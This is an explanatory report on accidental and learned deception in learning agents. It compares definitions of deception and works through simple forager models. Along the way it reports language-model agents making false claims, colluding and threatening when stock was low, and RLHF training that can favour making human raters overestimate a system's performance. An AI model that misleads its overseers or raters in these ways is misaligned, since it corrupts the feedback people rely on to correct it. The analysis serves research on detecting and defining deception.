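# Accidental deception in learning agents: the roles of hunger and of poorly fitted opponents

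## How a learning agent can mislead without being built to

Accidental deception occurs when one agent's behaviour gives another agent a false belief that neither the first agent nor its designers intended. Suppose two agents forage in a field with one berry patch on the left and another on the right. The first agent has gone a long time without food, so it checks the left patch, where berries have grown before. The patch is empty. The second agent has watched the first on many earlier days, but the first was always well fed then, and when well fed it walks to a patch only if it can already see berries there. So the second agent takes the walk as evidence of food and heads left too.

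In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot or a game-playing program. This report calls the second agent the opponent, though the two agents' interests may conflict only partly. The opponent's "belief" can be as simple as an estimate of where the food is, which guides its movements. Whether the episode counts as deception depends on which of several competing definitions one uses.

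The opponent can form a false belief in two ways, and both occur in the berry field. First, hunger can change what the first agent does, so that a walk that used to go with food no longer does. The opponent can't see the hunger, so even a well-trained one will sometimes guess wrong. Second, the opponent may have learned too little about the first agent, or learned its old habits too exactly, and will then misread it even without hunger.

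Very few experiments have varied an agent's hunger and counted an observer's mistakes, or held the agent fixed while varying how well its opponent fits it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as how scarcity affects aggression or how accidental information becomes communication. For instance, in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied language models that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation and emailed one another. When inventory was low, the odds that an email contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat were 1.58 times as high. But low stock is not quite the same as hunger, and Li and colleagues report an association without claiming that low stock caused the difference.

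### Rewards, private states and cues

A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into an action. In reinforcement learning nobody writes the policy by hand. The agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The long-run total matters, not just the next reward. The usual objective is the expected value of

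r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this sum mentions what other agents believe. If their beliefs come to matter, it is only because they affect the reward.

A private state is anything inside an agent that influences its behaviour and that others cannot observe, like the energy level of the forager. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated food sharing between two agents. One agent, the Possessor, could eat food or pass it to a Partner that had no access to any. In part of the study, the Possessor could not see the Partner's energy level. It saw only an "emotional expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from that level. The Possessor learned to infer energy levels from these displays by using its own energy level and display, then applied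 what it had learned to the Partner. Yoshida and Man state openly that this method assumes both agents produce their displays in the same way. If the Partner's displays had followed a different rule, the Possessor would presumably have inferred the wrong energy level, without the Partner doing anything to cause the error.

Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, relies on a similar assumption in games. It easily provides opponents of roughly the right skill, but the agent meets only behaviour much like its own, so its predictions may hold only for opponents like itself.

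Biologists who study animal communication distinguish cues from signals. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, calls a behaviour a signal if it evolved to affect the receiver and the receiver's response evolved to be affected by it. If only the receiver has adapted, it is a cue. A predator's height is a cue because other animals can judge danger by it, although predators did not grow tall to inform them. For trained agents, we can substitute learning for evolution, and the hungry forager's walk then starts out as a cue.

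Cues of this sort arise easily. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, evolved simulated robots that searched an arena for food. In one experiment, the robots could only flash blue light at random. As they got better at finding food and staying beside it, more of the flashes came from there. In every generation after the second, the light was brighter near the food than elsewhere, and the robots soon evolved to approach the light. The light was an accurate cue to food, but a cue starts to mislead when the circumstances that made it accurate change, and hunger can change them.

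### Hunger is not the same as shortage

For an artificial agent, hunger is an internal variable that rises as food or energy runs down and changes what the agent does or what a reward is worth to it. One well-known way of building it comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define a drive, D, which measures how far the body's internal state H is from its ideal level, the setpoint. If an outcome adds an amount K to that state, its reward is the drop in drive:

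r = D(H) − D(H + K)

A meal's value is the amount by which it reduces drive. If drive were proportional to the deficit, a bite would have the same value at any level of hunger, as long as it did not overshoot the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin therefore choose a drive that grows faster than the deficit, which makes food more valuable to a hungrier animal.

Yoshida and Man defined drive as the square of the deficit. In one of their environments the setpoint is 0, energy falls by 0.003 at each step, a meal adds 0.1, and the reward is 100 times the drop in drive. With those settings, a meal gives a reward of about 8.8 to an agent whose energy is at −0.5 and about 1.0 to an agent at −0.1, so the hungrier agent gets nearly nine times the reward from the same meal. If a trip reduces the reward of both agents by the same amount, the hungrier one should accept a much lower chance of finding food,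 which is how it ends up in an empty patch.

Hunger can influence an agent through more than its reward. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which proposes machines that monitor and regulate their own internal condition, describes energy variables that also act on the policy directly and on exploration, meaning the agent's readiness to try things whose outcome it does not know. The effect on exploration may be the bigger problem for an observer, because an exploring agent goes to places where it has no particular reason to expect food, so its destination carries little information about where the food is.

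Shortage and competition, by contrast, are features of the environment, and an agent can face them without having a hunger variable. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from play. Players learned aggressive policies when apples were scarce and a hit kept a player out for longer. They had no hunger variable, and an apple earned the same reward whether a player had collected none or fifty.

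A scarcer environment also doesn't necessarily make an agent hungrier. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation whose agents spend energy and earn it back by doing jobs, the experimenters cut the supply of jobs and expected the agents to struggle. But the agents spent on average 16.5 fewer units of energy per round when they competed and 18.5 fewer when they cooperated, in good part because choosing among fewer jobs took less effort. Two of the agents did better than before when cooperating, gaining nearly 1.3 units of energy for each unit they spent.

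Hunger can change a forager's movements even when it has no rival, while competition for scarce food means the forager benefits if a rival goes to the wrong place. Reducing only the food supply may increase both hunger and competition, in which case an experimenter could not tell which of them had produced the misleading behaviour.

### Opponents that learned too little or too exactly

Underfitting and overfitting are two ways any predictor can go wrong. Suppose a program predicts a house's electricity use from the outdoor temperature, in a place where the owners need heating in winter and cooling in summer, so use is high at both extremes. A program that can only draw a straight line will miss this pattern however much data it gets, and will make large errors even on the days it learned from. This is underfitting, and stopping the training too soon has much the same effect. A program flexible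 enough to run a curve through every recorded day will also fit accidents, such as the evening when the owners left the oven on. It will predict the recorded days very well but do poorly on new ones, which is overfitting. This is why it is standard to test a predictor on data it did not train on.

An opponent that predicts another agent can fail in the same ways. For example, it is underfitted if its model of the forager includes position and direction but not energy. The same walk indicates more food when the forager is fed than when it is hungry, but the opponent cannot tell these cases apart. It has to average them, so it expects too little food when the forager is fed and too much when the forager is hungry.

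*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) deals with a related limit, which is how many layers of "what does the other player think I will do?" an agent can work through. In one of its games, only the row player knows which payoff table applies, and the column player tries to infer it from the row player's moves. A row player that reasons more deeply can exploit those inferences. This player models its victim, so the result is good evidence that an opponent that reasons less deeply is easy to mislead, but weak evidence about accidental deception.

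An overfitted opponent may be excellent against the partners it trained with. The second agent in the berry field learned that its neighbour walks only towards visible berries, which was true on every day it had observed. This is commonly called overfitting to one's training partners, although a statistician could fairly object that the agent has not fitted any noise and has merely never seen a hungry day. The practical result is the same, since the agent predicts familiar behaviour accurately and makes errors with anything else. Self-play makes such overfitting more likely because every partner is a copy of the agent. More practice against the same partners can make an overfitted opponent worse, though it may cure one that trained too briefly.

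Researchers in this field also use "deceptive" to describe games whose rewards lead a learner away from the best strategy. In one such game, tested in *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), the learner picked flowers before they reached full value. No second agent had to believe anything false for the game to count as deceptive.

### How an accident becomes a habit

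Suppose the agents spend many more days in the berry field. While the opponent is searching the empty left patch, berries ripen on the right, and the first agent gets there alone and eats all of them. The learning algorithm then raises the probability of the actions that came before this large reward, including the walk to the left patch. It doesn't record why the walk led to more berries. As long as the opponent's policy stays fixed, the opponent is just part of the first agent's environment, like a wall, and going left before going right yields more berries in this environment than going right at once.

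If this happens often enough, the agent will begin to make the detour even when it is not hungry and has no reason to check the left patch. By then the opponent's false belief partly explains why the behaviour persists, and accidental misleading has become learned deception. Heather Roff, in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, accepts that present-day agents that train alongside others can learn to hide resources or give false information without understanding what deception is. We could distinguish the two cases by changing the opponent so that it no longer followed the agent. The learned detour would then waste time and bring no reward, so further training would remove it, whereas an agent that was only hungry would keep checking the left patch.

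The same thing can happen when the observer is a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's behaviour and training favours whatever they rate highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) examines the case in which the raters see only part of what the system did. Even if no designer intends it, training can then favour a policy that makes the raters overestimate the system's performance more than they did before, because the overestimate raises the score.

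Some evidence suggests that such habits usually grow out of existing behaviour, though it comes from simulations of honest communication. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, put agents with small lights on a grid containing food. When the agents initially neither used their lights nor moved, communication emerged in none of the 500 runs of 1,000 generations each, although it would have helped them. It could emerge when the experimenters supplied half of it in advance, by starting with agents that either lit up on food or tended to move towards lights. In the berry field, the opponent's reaction is the half that already exists. However, Blythe and Scott-Phillips deliberately removed any advantage from using the lights dishonestly, so their simulation can show where signals start but not how often they start as misleading ones.

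A cue can quickly become a signal. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) evolved pairs of simulated foragers in which only the sender could detect food and could adjust the strength of its signal. The pairs relied on timing instead of signal strength, because a sender that had found food close to the nest came back sooner. On average, receivers began to beat the best score possible without communication only 1.4 generations after the senders' timing first varied with the location of the food. No population later switched to signal strength, even though pairs forced to use it scored higher (0.510 against 0.472). A misleading habit might become fixed in a similar way. But these senders and receivers gained from understanding each other, whereas an opponent that keeps losing meals has good reason to stop responding,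 if it is still learning.

It is hard to tell whether monkeys' false alarm calls are a by-product or a habit. Some monkeys give alarm calls around food when there is no predator, and the others may run and leave the food behind. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, the rate of such calls rose with competition, although the researchers allow that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress. Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014), in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys*, tested the accidental explanation that stress from competition causes the calls, and rejected it. A follow-up on captive capuchins, summarised by Moran (2017), found a larger role for anxiety. The monkeys that called were more anxious, but anxiety did not fully account for the calls, and associative learning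 may have contributed. This is roughly what one would expect if nervous calls had occasionally freed up food and the food had reinforced the calling. Moran also credits the monkeys with some control over whether they call, which leaves room for a less accidental explanation.

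## Definitions that separate accident, learned deception and intent

Whether the hungry forager deceived its neighbour depends on the definition of deception, and researchers often don't give one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception. Researchers who do define it mostly agree that somebody has to end up with a worse picture of the world, but they disagree about what else is required.

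Three versions of the berry field show the disagreement. In the misread walk, a hungry forager checks the left patch for berries, and its opponent misreads the walk that one time. In the learned detour, the forager has made a habit of the trip because it drew the opponent away, and now goes left even when well fed. In the planned feint, the forager has a model of its opponent, predicts that walking left will make the opponent expect berries there, and walks left for that reason.

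### Deception as something done on purpose

According to the usual dictionary definition, to deceive people is to cause them to believe something false. By this definition, all three foragers would be deceivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that a white object that looks red in a certain light would be one too. The definition also covers honest speakers. Steffi would deceive Paul if she told him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he thought she meant C. S. Lewis. She would also deceive him if she were wrong about whether there is a talk on Friday and he believed her.

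Many philosophers, among them Thomas Carson and James Mahon, therefore hold that deception is intentional. On the traditional definition, deceivers intentionally cause a false belief that they know or believe to be false. Paul's mix-up about the two Lewises doesn't count as deception because nobody caused it intentionally. Steffi did mean Paul to believe what she told him about Friday, but her mistake doesn't count either, because she didn't believe it was false. Philosophers in this tradition use "mislead" more broadly, for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

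Carson adjusts the definition to allow for a deceiver who has no view on whether the belief is true. If Michael convinces Gertrude that an unsafe bridge is safe, he has deceived her even if he had no idea whether it was. Mahon adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief through evidence. Someone who makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain has not deceived him, but someone who convinces him by writing a bogus book about them has. The evidence need not be a statement. Kant's example was packing a bag, as though for a holiday, in order to catch a thief. So a walk across a field can deceive, but only if it is planned as a feint and the opponent falls for it.

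Other philosophers accept unintentional deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan go furthest, because under their definition one can deceive people by letting them go on without a true belief. The forager would then be a deceiver for not revealing its hunger. Mahon replies that this keeps someone ignorant, which is different from giving them a false belief.

Alfred Mele argues that deception can be unintentional. He once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but it was false, and he concludes that he deceived his son unintentionally. He appeals to ordinary usage, in which "unless I am deceived" means "unless I am mistaken", and says there is a matching active sense in which to deceive is just to cause a false belief. One can reply that this argument assumes that deceiving and causing a false belief are the same thing, which the traditional view denies.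 Mele's sense is useful for machines because we can apply it without finding out what a robot intended. But it covers both the misread walk and the planned feint, so it does not help to distinguish them.

### Misleading that pays

Fireflies and butterflies mislead other animals without, as far as anyone can tell, intending to. To cover such cases, the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced the traditional definition's two mental conditions, false belief and intention. He requires that the signal move probabilities in the wrong direction and that the sender systematically benefit. Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that benefit can replace intention because both rule out chance. If a misleading signal benefits the sender, natural selection or learning will make it recur, so the receiver's error is no accident. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* adds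 that nobody has to enjoy the benefit, as long as rewarded behaviour happens more often.

However, a sender may benefit without anything reinforcing its behaviour. Skyrms compares what the sender gets with what it would have got if the receiver had known the truth. Fallis and Lewis accept his general idea but construct games in which this comparison gives the wrong answer. In one game, a misleading signal earns its sender 4 points, and the sender would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's test. But the sender also has an uninformative signal that earns 12, and the signals it currently sends in that situation earn 4.5 on average. In the standard evolutionary model, a signal becomes more common only if it earns more than the average, so the misleading signal will become less common and could be a mere mistake.

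In another of their games, Skyrms's test makes the opposite error and misses deception. A misleading signal earns the sender 5 points against an average of 2.9, so reward makes the signal more common. The test finds no deception because the sender would have earned 10 if the receiver had known the truth.

This correction also suits learning agents. The misread walk may have left the forager with more berries than usual, but it counts as deception only if that gain makes the forager more likely to repeat the walk. In the learned detour, the gain has had this effect. Skyrms also requires that the receiver lose by the exchange. Fallis and Lewis drop this requirement because the receiver's loss does not explain why the sender keeps signalling, and because people tell white lies for the listener's good.

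*Altruistic deception* (Birch, 2019) also starts from white lies, and defines deception as the strategic exploitation of a receiver. For the walk in the berry field to count as deception under this definition, it must get the opponent to go left. It must also make berries on the left seem more likely when there are none, and going left must be worthwhile when there are berries there. Finally, the walk must belong to a strategy that has survived at least partly because of the consequences of the opponent's response. The learned detour meets this last condition, but the misread walk does not.

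Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that theories of this kind, and Skyrms's in particular, count too much as deception. He treats sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel of communication when their interests only partly coincide. Each has its own measure of how serious an error is, so even a good arrangement between them can leave some errors in place. Some of these arrangements are fully cooperative, with neither side exploiting the other, yet the theories still class them as deceptive. The objection is weaker for the learned detour, where the opponent gets an empty patch and nothing in return.

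### What the behaviour is for

On the functional view, a behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it misleads someone as a result. The sender does not have to benefit. A thing's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it still exists. For example, the function of hearts is to beat, because animals with beating hearts survived.

Fireflies are the standard example. Males of the genus *Photinus* fly over meadows flashing a yellow-green light. When a *Photinus* female on the ground flashes back in the right way, the male comes down and they mate. A female of another genus, *Photuris*, may answer the male's flash as a *Photinus* female would, then catch and eat him when he comes down.

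On the functional view she has deceived him, although she has no aim of misleading him. She flashes because food tends to come down when she does. She doesn't need to know that the male takes her for a mate, or for anything at all. Her flash has to mislead because males would not come down to a signal that honestly announced a predator, so over many generations the females with the misleading flash got the meals. The meal keeps the behaviour going, and misleading the male is how the behaviour produces the meal. The learned detour has the same structure. The forager goes left because berries tend to follow, and they follow only because the opponent draws the wrong conclusion.

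By contrast, a low-ranking male monkey will sometimes give the leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join the group. The others flee up the trees, and the stranger cannot join. The function of this call is to mislead. If the same monkey mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the same call, the others again flee from a leopard that does not exist, but this is not deception. Monkeys call at what looks like a leopard because such calls have warned others of real ones, and this call failed to do that. Mele's remark about the keys is the same kind of mistake, because he was passing on what he believed, which is the function of a sincere report.

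A bystander could not tell the two calls apart by sound alone, because they differ in their history. That history is easier to study in trained agents, since an experimenter can record the whole of training, while no biologist can record a monkey's whole past. But histories can be mixed. Walking left may have helped a forager on some days because it found berries there and on others because the walk drew the opponent away. Birch's definition covers such a walk, because the opponent's response need only partly explain why the strategy survived. The functional view needs a rule for mixed histories too, and it is not obvious where to draw the line. It also implies that the first predatory flash, produced by a chance mutation, was not yet deception, even though it lured a male to his death as later flashes did.

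Defenders of the functional view extend it to people. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils, which people thought beautiful, plausibly because wide pupils suggest sexual arousal. The women wanted to look attractive and could not have known about this link, so on the functional view they deceived their admirers without intending to.

Other theories of animal deception also classify the use of belladonna as deception, independently of the functional view. This matters because the argument may seem circular, using belladonna as evidence for the functional view and the functional view as the reason for calling belladonna deception. The drug produces a misleading signal from which the women systematically benefited, as Skyrms requires, and it exploits a response that serves admirers well when the arousal is real, as Birch requires. It also resembles animal cases,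 such as colouring that makes horns look bigger than they are.

This answers the charge of circularity, but it need not persuade anyone who holds the traditional view. None of the theories that agree about belladonna requires intent, so their agreement is not neutral evidence that intent is unnecessary. A traditionalist can say that "deceive" has an extended sense for insects and that the women misled without deceiving. A better reason to adopt the functional view for learning agents is that it captures a real difference between the misread walk and the learned detour, which the traditional view classes together as unintended.

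### When the opponent catches up

Whether a signal misleads depends on how well the receiver fits the senders it meets. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* puts numbers on a simplified version of the firefly story. Before seeing a flash, a firefly assigns a probability of 1/3 to a mate being nearby, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. As long as only mates flash, a flash makes the firefly certain that a mate is nearby. When the first predator copies the signal, the firefly therefore lowers its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, even though a predator is there.

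If the prey adapt until their expectations match the true mix of flashers, a flash rules out "nothing" and leaves a probability of 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. When a predator flashes, the probability the prey assign to the truth now doubles. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the adapted prey are not misled, and that the predator is sneaky but no longer deceptive. They compare the flash to a shell game with a ball under one of three cups. If a player turns over the third cup and finds nothing, the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The player has learned something, even though one of those two cups is a wrong answer that has become more probable.

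A reader's comment below the essay shows that this account is incomplete. Suppose everyone knows that, of every 100 people, 49 are good and say so, 49 are bad and admit it, and 2 are bad but claim to be good. When a stranger tells you that he is good, the probability that he is good rises from 49% to 96%. If he is one of the liars, you are now much further from the truth about him, even though you know exactly how common liars are.

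The berry field is closer to the liars than to the shell game. Even an opponent that has learned exactly how often its neighbour is hungry will treat a walk to the left as some evidence of berries, and on a hungry day this moves its estimate away from the truth. Averaged over many days, watching its neighbour still makes its estimates more accurate. An opponent that has never seen a hungry day does not get this benefit, because it treats every walk as much stronger evidence than it is.

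Gregory McWhirter builds this kind of poor fit into his definition of deception. As Fallis and Lewis describe it, the receiver has adapted to the average sender, and an individual sender deceives when it gains by using a signal differently from the rest. Fallis and Lewis object that if the whole population misleads in the same way, nobody deviates, so nothing counts as deception. The definition can also count accidents as deception. An opponent used to well-fed foragers will misread one that is often hungry, and if the hungry forager happens to gain, it counts as a deceiver even though nothing has reinforced its behaviour.

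### Reading intention from choices

Artificial agents usually can't reliably state what they intend. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore keeps the traditional definition of deception but defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. It intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its choice, meaning it would have chosen differently had the effect already been in place. Agent S deceives agent T about a false statement when S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the statement, and S does not.

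The main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. It defends or retreats, and its rival sees this and then attacks or holds back. The defender gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The rival gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or holding back against a strong one. In one Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, the defender always defends and the rival attacks only if it sees a retreat.

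A weak defender's bluff at this equilibrium meets all the conditions for deception. The rival holds back, as it would if it knew the defender was strong, and it would attack if it knew the defender was weak, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender bluffs to keep the rival away, because if the rival was never going to attack, the defender could retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2. And since the defender defends whether it is strong or weak, its behaviour gives no sign that it believes itself strong. By contrast, a submarine that sends its partner an honest message about a minefield has not deceived anyone if the message arrives garbled, and neither has a tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call.

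Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, make the test of intention exact. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even if he foresaw it. In general, let π be the policy the agent chose, π̂ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The central condition is

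E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

In words, if the outcomes in Y were guaranteed, the alternative would be at least as good as what the agent actually did. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes meets this condition, which excludes side effects. The set of circumstances in which Y is guaranteed must also be as small as possible, so that outcomes that would have come about by luck don't count as intended.

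An example with invented numbers shows how this separates the foragers. Suppose the right patch holds 10 berries, which the forager eats alone if the opponent is away and otherwise shares equally, and that walking to the left first reduces the forager's payoff by the equivalent of 1 berry. Going straight to the right yields 5, while a detour that draws the opponent to the left yields 10 − 1 = 9. If the opponent were guaranteed to go left anyway, going straight to the right would yield 10. This is at least as good as the detour, so drawing the opponent away was the reason for the detour. The hungry forager of the misread walk knows of no food except a 30% chance of 10 berries on the left. Walking there also reduces its payoff by 1, so the walk is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 on average. Staying put would be worth 0 even if the opponent's trip were guaranteed. The walk is still the better choice,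 so the opponent's trip was a side effect.

These calculations use the agent's own picture of the world, which may be wrong or, in a simple agent, hardly exist. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that relies only on behaviour. Experimenters can run it in a laboratory by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policy only when it gains by switching.

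For the learned detour, the result seems to depend on whether the agent is still learning. If training has stopped and the forager cannot see where its opponent is heading, it will keep making the detour even when the opponent's trip is guaranteed, but it will drop the detour if training continues. The definition leaves open whether to test the forager alone or together with its learning process. One could reasonably say that the forager has no intention and the learning process supplies something like one, or treat the two as a single agent, in which case the detour is intentional.

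An earlier definition by the same group, from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), avoids the problem by leaving out belief and intention. In one of their examples, an AI is rewarded for predicting precisely where a diamond is. It answers in coordinates that the human operator can't understand, so the operator has to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault. Because the definition ignores intention, it counts this as an incentive to deceive, although the confusion is only a side effect. It would apparently also cover a forager whose hunger sometimes takes it to empty patches, even if its opponent had learned all it could. But the definition applies only at equilibrium, so it does not cover an opponent that has learned its neighbour badly. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli suggest that later work might separate intentional from unintentional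 deception.

Heather Roff argues in IEEE Spectrum that intent requires a theory of mind, meaning that an agent has some understanding of itself and can reason about what others want and intend. If deception requires intent, a machine without a theory of mind cannot deceive on its own, and any intent must belong to a person who uses it as a tool. Because such machines can still learn to mislead, Roff considers dropping the intent requirement. Deception could then be unintentional, either by action or by omission, as when a badly specified tax assistant leaves some income off a return.

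Roff's premise that intent requires a theory of mind is open to challenge. In the 2024 paper, a robot sent to fetch coffee counts as intending to get the beans because it would skip that step if it already had them, which requires no theory of mind. The 2023 definition of deception doesn't require one either, since S must intend T's decision but need not have any idea of T's beliefs. Someone who shares Roff's view of intent will think this definition too weak, because it allows an agent to deceive on purpose without representing anyone as believing anything.

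### The accounts applied to three foragers

In the table, the opponent goes left and finds nothing in every case.

| Account | Misread walk | Learned detour | Planned feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional view of Carson and Mahon | No | No | Yes |
| Mele; Chisholm and Feehan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skyrms, as corrected by Fallis and Lewis | No, even after a lucky gain | Yes | Yes, if such feints pay |
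| McWhirter | Yes, if the forager gains and most others walk honestly | Yes, if most others walk honestly | Yes, if it pays and most others walk honestly |
| Birch | No | Yes | Yes, if planning belongs to a strategy that has survived because it pays |
| Functional view | No | Yes | Yes |
| Roff, with intent dropped | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, at equilibrium | Yes, at equilibrium | Yes, at equilibrium |
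| Ward and colleagues, 2023 | No | Depends on whether learning continues | Yes |

On most of these accounts, the misread walk is not deception. Mele's verdict relies on a sense of the word that would also make him a deceiver in the keys example, and McWhirter's depends on whether the forager happened to gain. "Accidental misleading" is therefore a more accurate name for this case than "accidental deception".

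The choice of definition matters most for the learned detour. Someone who wants to know whether the forager is to blame, or whether it will invent new tricks when the old one fails, has reason to insist on intent, because a forager that only repeats what worked has no plan to adapt. The opponent more urgently needs to know whether the misleading will continue, and definitions based on benefit or function are more useful for that. They count the detour as deception because something keeps producing it, whether or not the forager knows why the berries are still there.

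## Simple models of hunger and of poorly fitted opponents

Hunger and a poorly fitted opponent can both lead a forager to make the same trip to an empty patch. Small models with explicit numbers show how much each contributes, and when accidental deception would begin to benefit the forager. The models of hidden hunger, the detour and trust are illustrations, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The last model, the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith published in 1991, is the standard model in biology of how animals signal need.

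### Hidden hunger

Food lies at one of two sites, left or right, with equal chance. A fed forager walks to the site with the food 90% of the time. A hungry one picks a site at random, so it walks to the food only 50% of the time. The opponent sees the forager walk left but cannot see whether it is hungry, and has to estimate the probability that the food is there.

If the opponent has trained only on fed foragers, it reasons by Bayes' rule:

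(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

On a hungry day, the correct probability that the food is on the left is 0.5, because the walk carries no information. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. Someone who always answers 0.5 loses exactly 1 bit each time. The opponent that believes 0.9 loses 0.15 bits when the food is on the left and 3.32 bits when it isn't. These outcomes are equally likely on hungry days, so its average loss is 1.74 bits, which is worse than if it had ignored the forager and always answered 0.5.

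Suppose the opponent met hungry foragers on a quarter of its training days. Its belief after seeing a forager walk left is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The table gives average losses in bits for this opponent and some others.

| Opponent | Fed day | Hungry day | Average if a quarter of days are hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on fed days (believes 0.9) | 0.47 | 1.74 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the true mixture (believes 0.8) | 0.52 | 1.32 | 0.72 |
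| Able to see hunger (believes 0.9 or 0.5) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Ignores the walk (believes 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column separates the two causes of error. Training on the wrong mixture adds 0.06 bits, the difference between 0.79 and 0.72 before rounding. Hidden hunger adds another 0.12 bits, which no amount of training on walks alone can remove. So when a quarter of days are hungry, hidden hunger adds about twice as much error as poor training. If half the days were hungry, poor training would add more error than hidden hunger, 0.22 bits compared with 0.15. An opponent that has only seen fed foragers would do better to ignore them once more than about 42% of days were hungry.

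A more accurate belief does not always lead to a better decision. If the opponent can only choose between left and right, it will follow the forager to an empty site whether it puts the probability of food there at 0.8 or 0.9. The difference matters if the opponent has an alternative, such as staying at a patch that always yields 85% as much food as the uncertain site does when it has food. The opponent would leave this patch if its belief were 0.9, but stay if it were 0.8.

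In the model, the opponent trains on enough days to learn the training frequencies exactly, and then stops learning. The forager does not learn. It gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes, so they are accidental, however large.

### When the detour pays

Now let the forager learn. A walk to an empty site draws the opponent away from food that the forager can eat later. Let p be the amount by which the walk raises the chance that the opponent goes to the wrong site, V the value to the forager of the food this saves, and c the cost of the detour in time or risk. On average, reward strengthens the detour if

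pV > c

Under this condition, accidental misleading becomes learned deception. Suppose p is 0.6 and c is 2. If the food is worth 3, the expected saving is 1.8, so the detour loses 0.2 on average and training will remove it. If the food is worth 5, the expected saving is 3, so the detour gains 1 on average and training will keep it.

Hunger can make this difference even when the field and the opponent stay the same. With the squared drive that Yoshida and Man used, a meal of one unit is worth 2² − 1² = 3 to a forager two units short of its setpoint, and 3² − 2² = 5 to a forager three units short.

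However, this works only if the forager gives up something other than energy to make the detour. If it gives up energy, hunger makes that loss feel larger too. With the same squared drive, a forager two units short of its setpoint would give up at most 0.54 of a meal for the detour, and one three units short would give up at most 0.56, so hunger hardly affects the decision. An experimenter who wants to see hunger produce misleading behaviour should therefore make the detour take time or add danger rather than use energy, and one who finds no effect should check whether the detour used energy.

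The value p is a difference, so if the opponent follows the forager 60% of the time but would have gone to the wrong site 30% of the time anyway, p is only 0.3. Even if the food is worth 5, the expected saving is then only 1.5, which is less than the cost.

A habit learned because of hunger can spread to days when it does more harm than good. Suppose the forager is two units short on half of its days and three units short on the other half, but its policy does not depend on its energy level. Learning is driven only by the average result, a gain of 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4. The forager therefore keeps making the detour on all days, including the less hungry ones, when the detour loses 0.2. If its policy did depend on its energy level, it would make the detour only on the hungrier days.

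The forager may also have an honest reason to go left. Suppose the food is worth 3 and the left site has a 20% chance of holding some. Looking for food there is then worth 0.6, and misleading the opponent is worth 1.8. Neither benefit alone outweighs the walk's penalty of 2, but together they are worth 2.4, so training preserves the habit of walking left. An observer could not attribute this habit to foraging or deception alone, since it would disappear if either benefit did.

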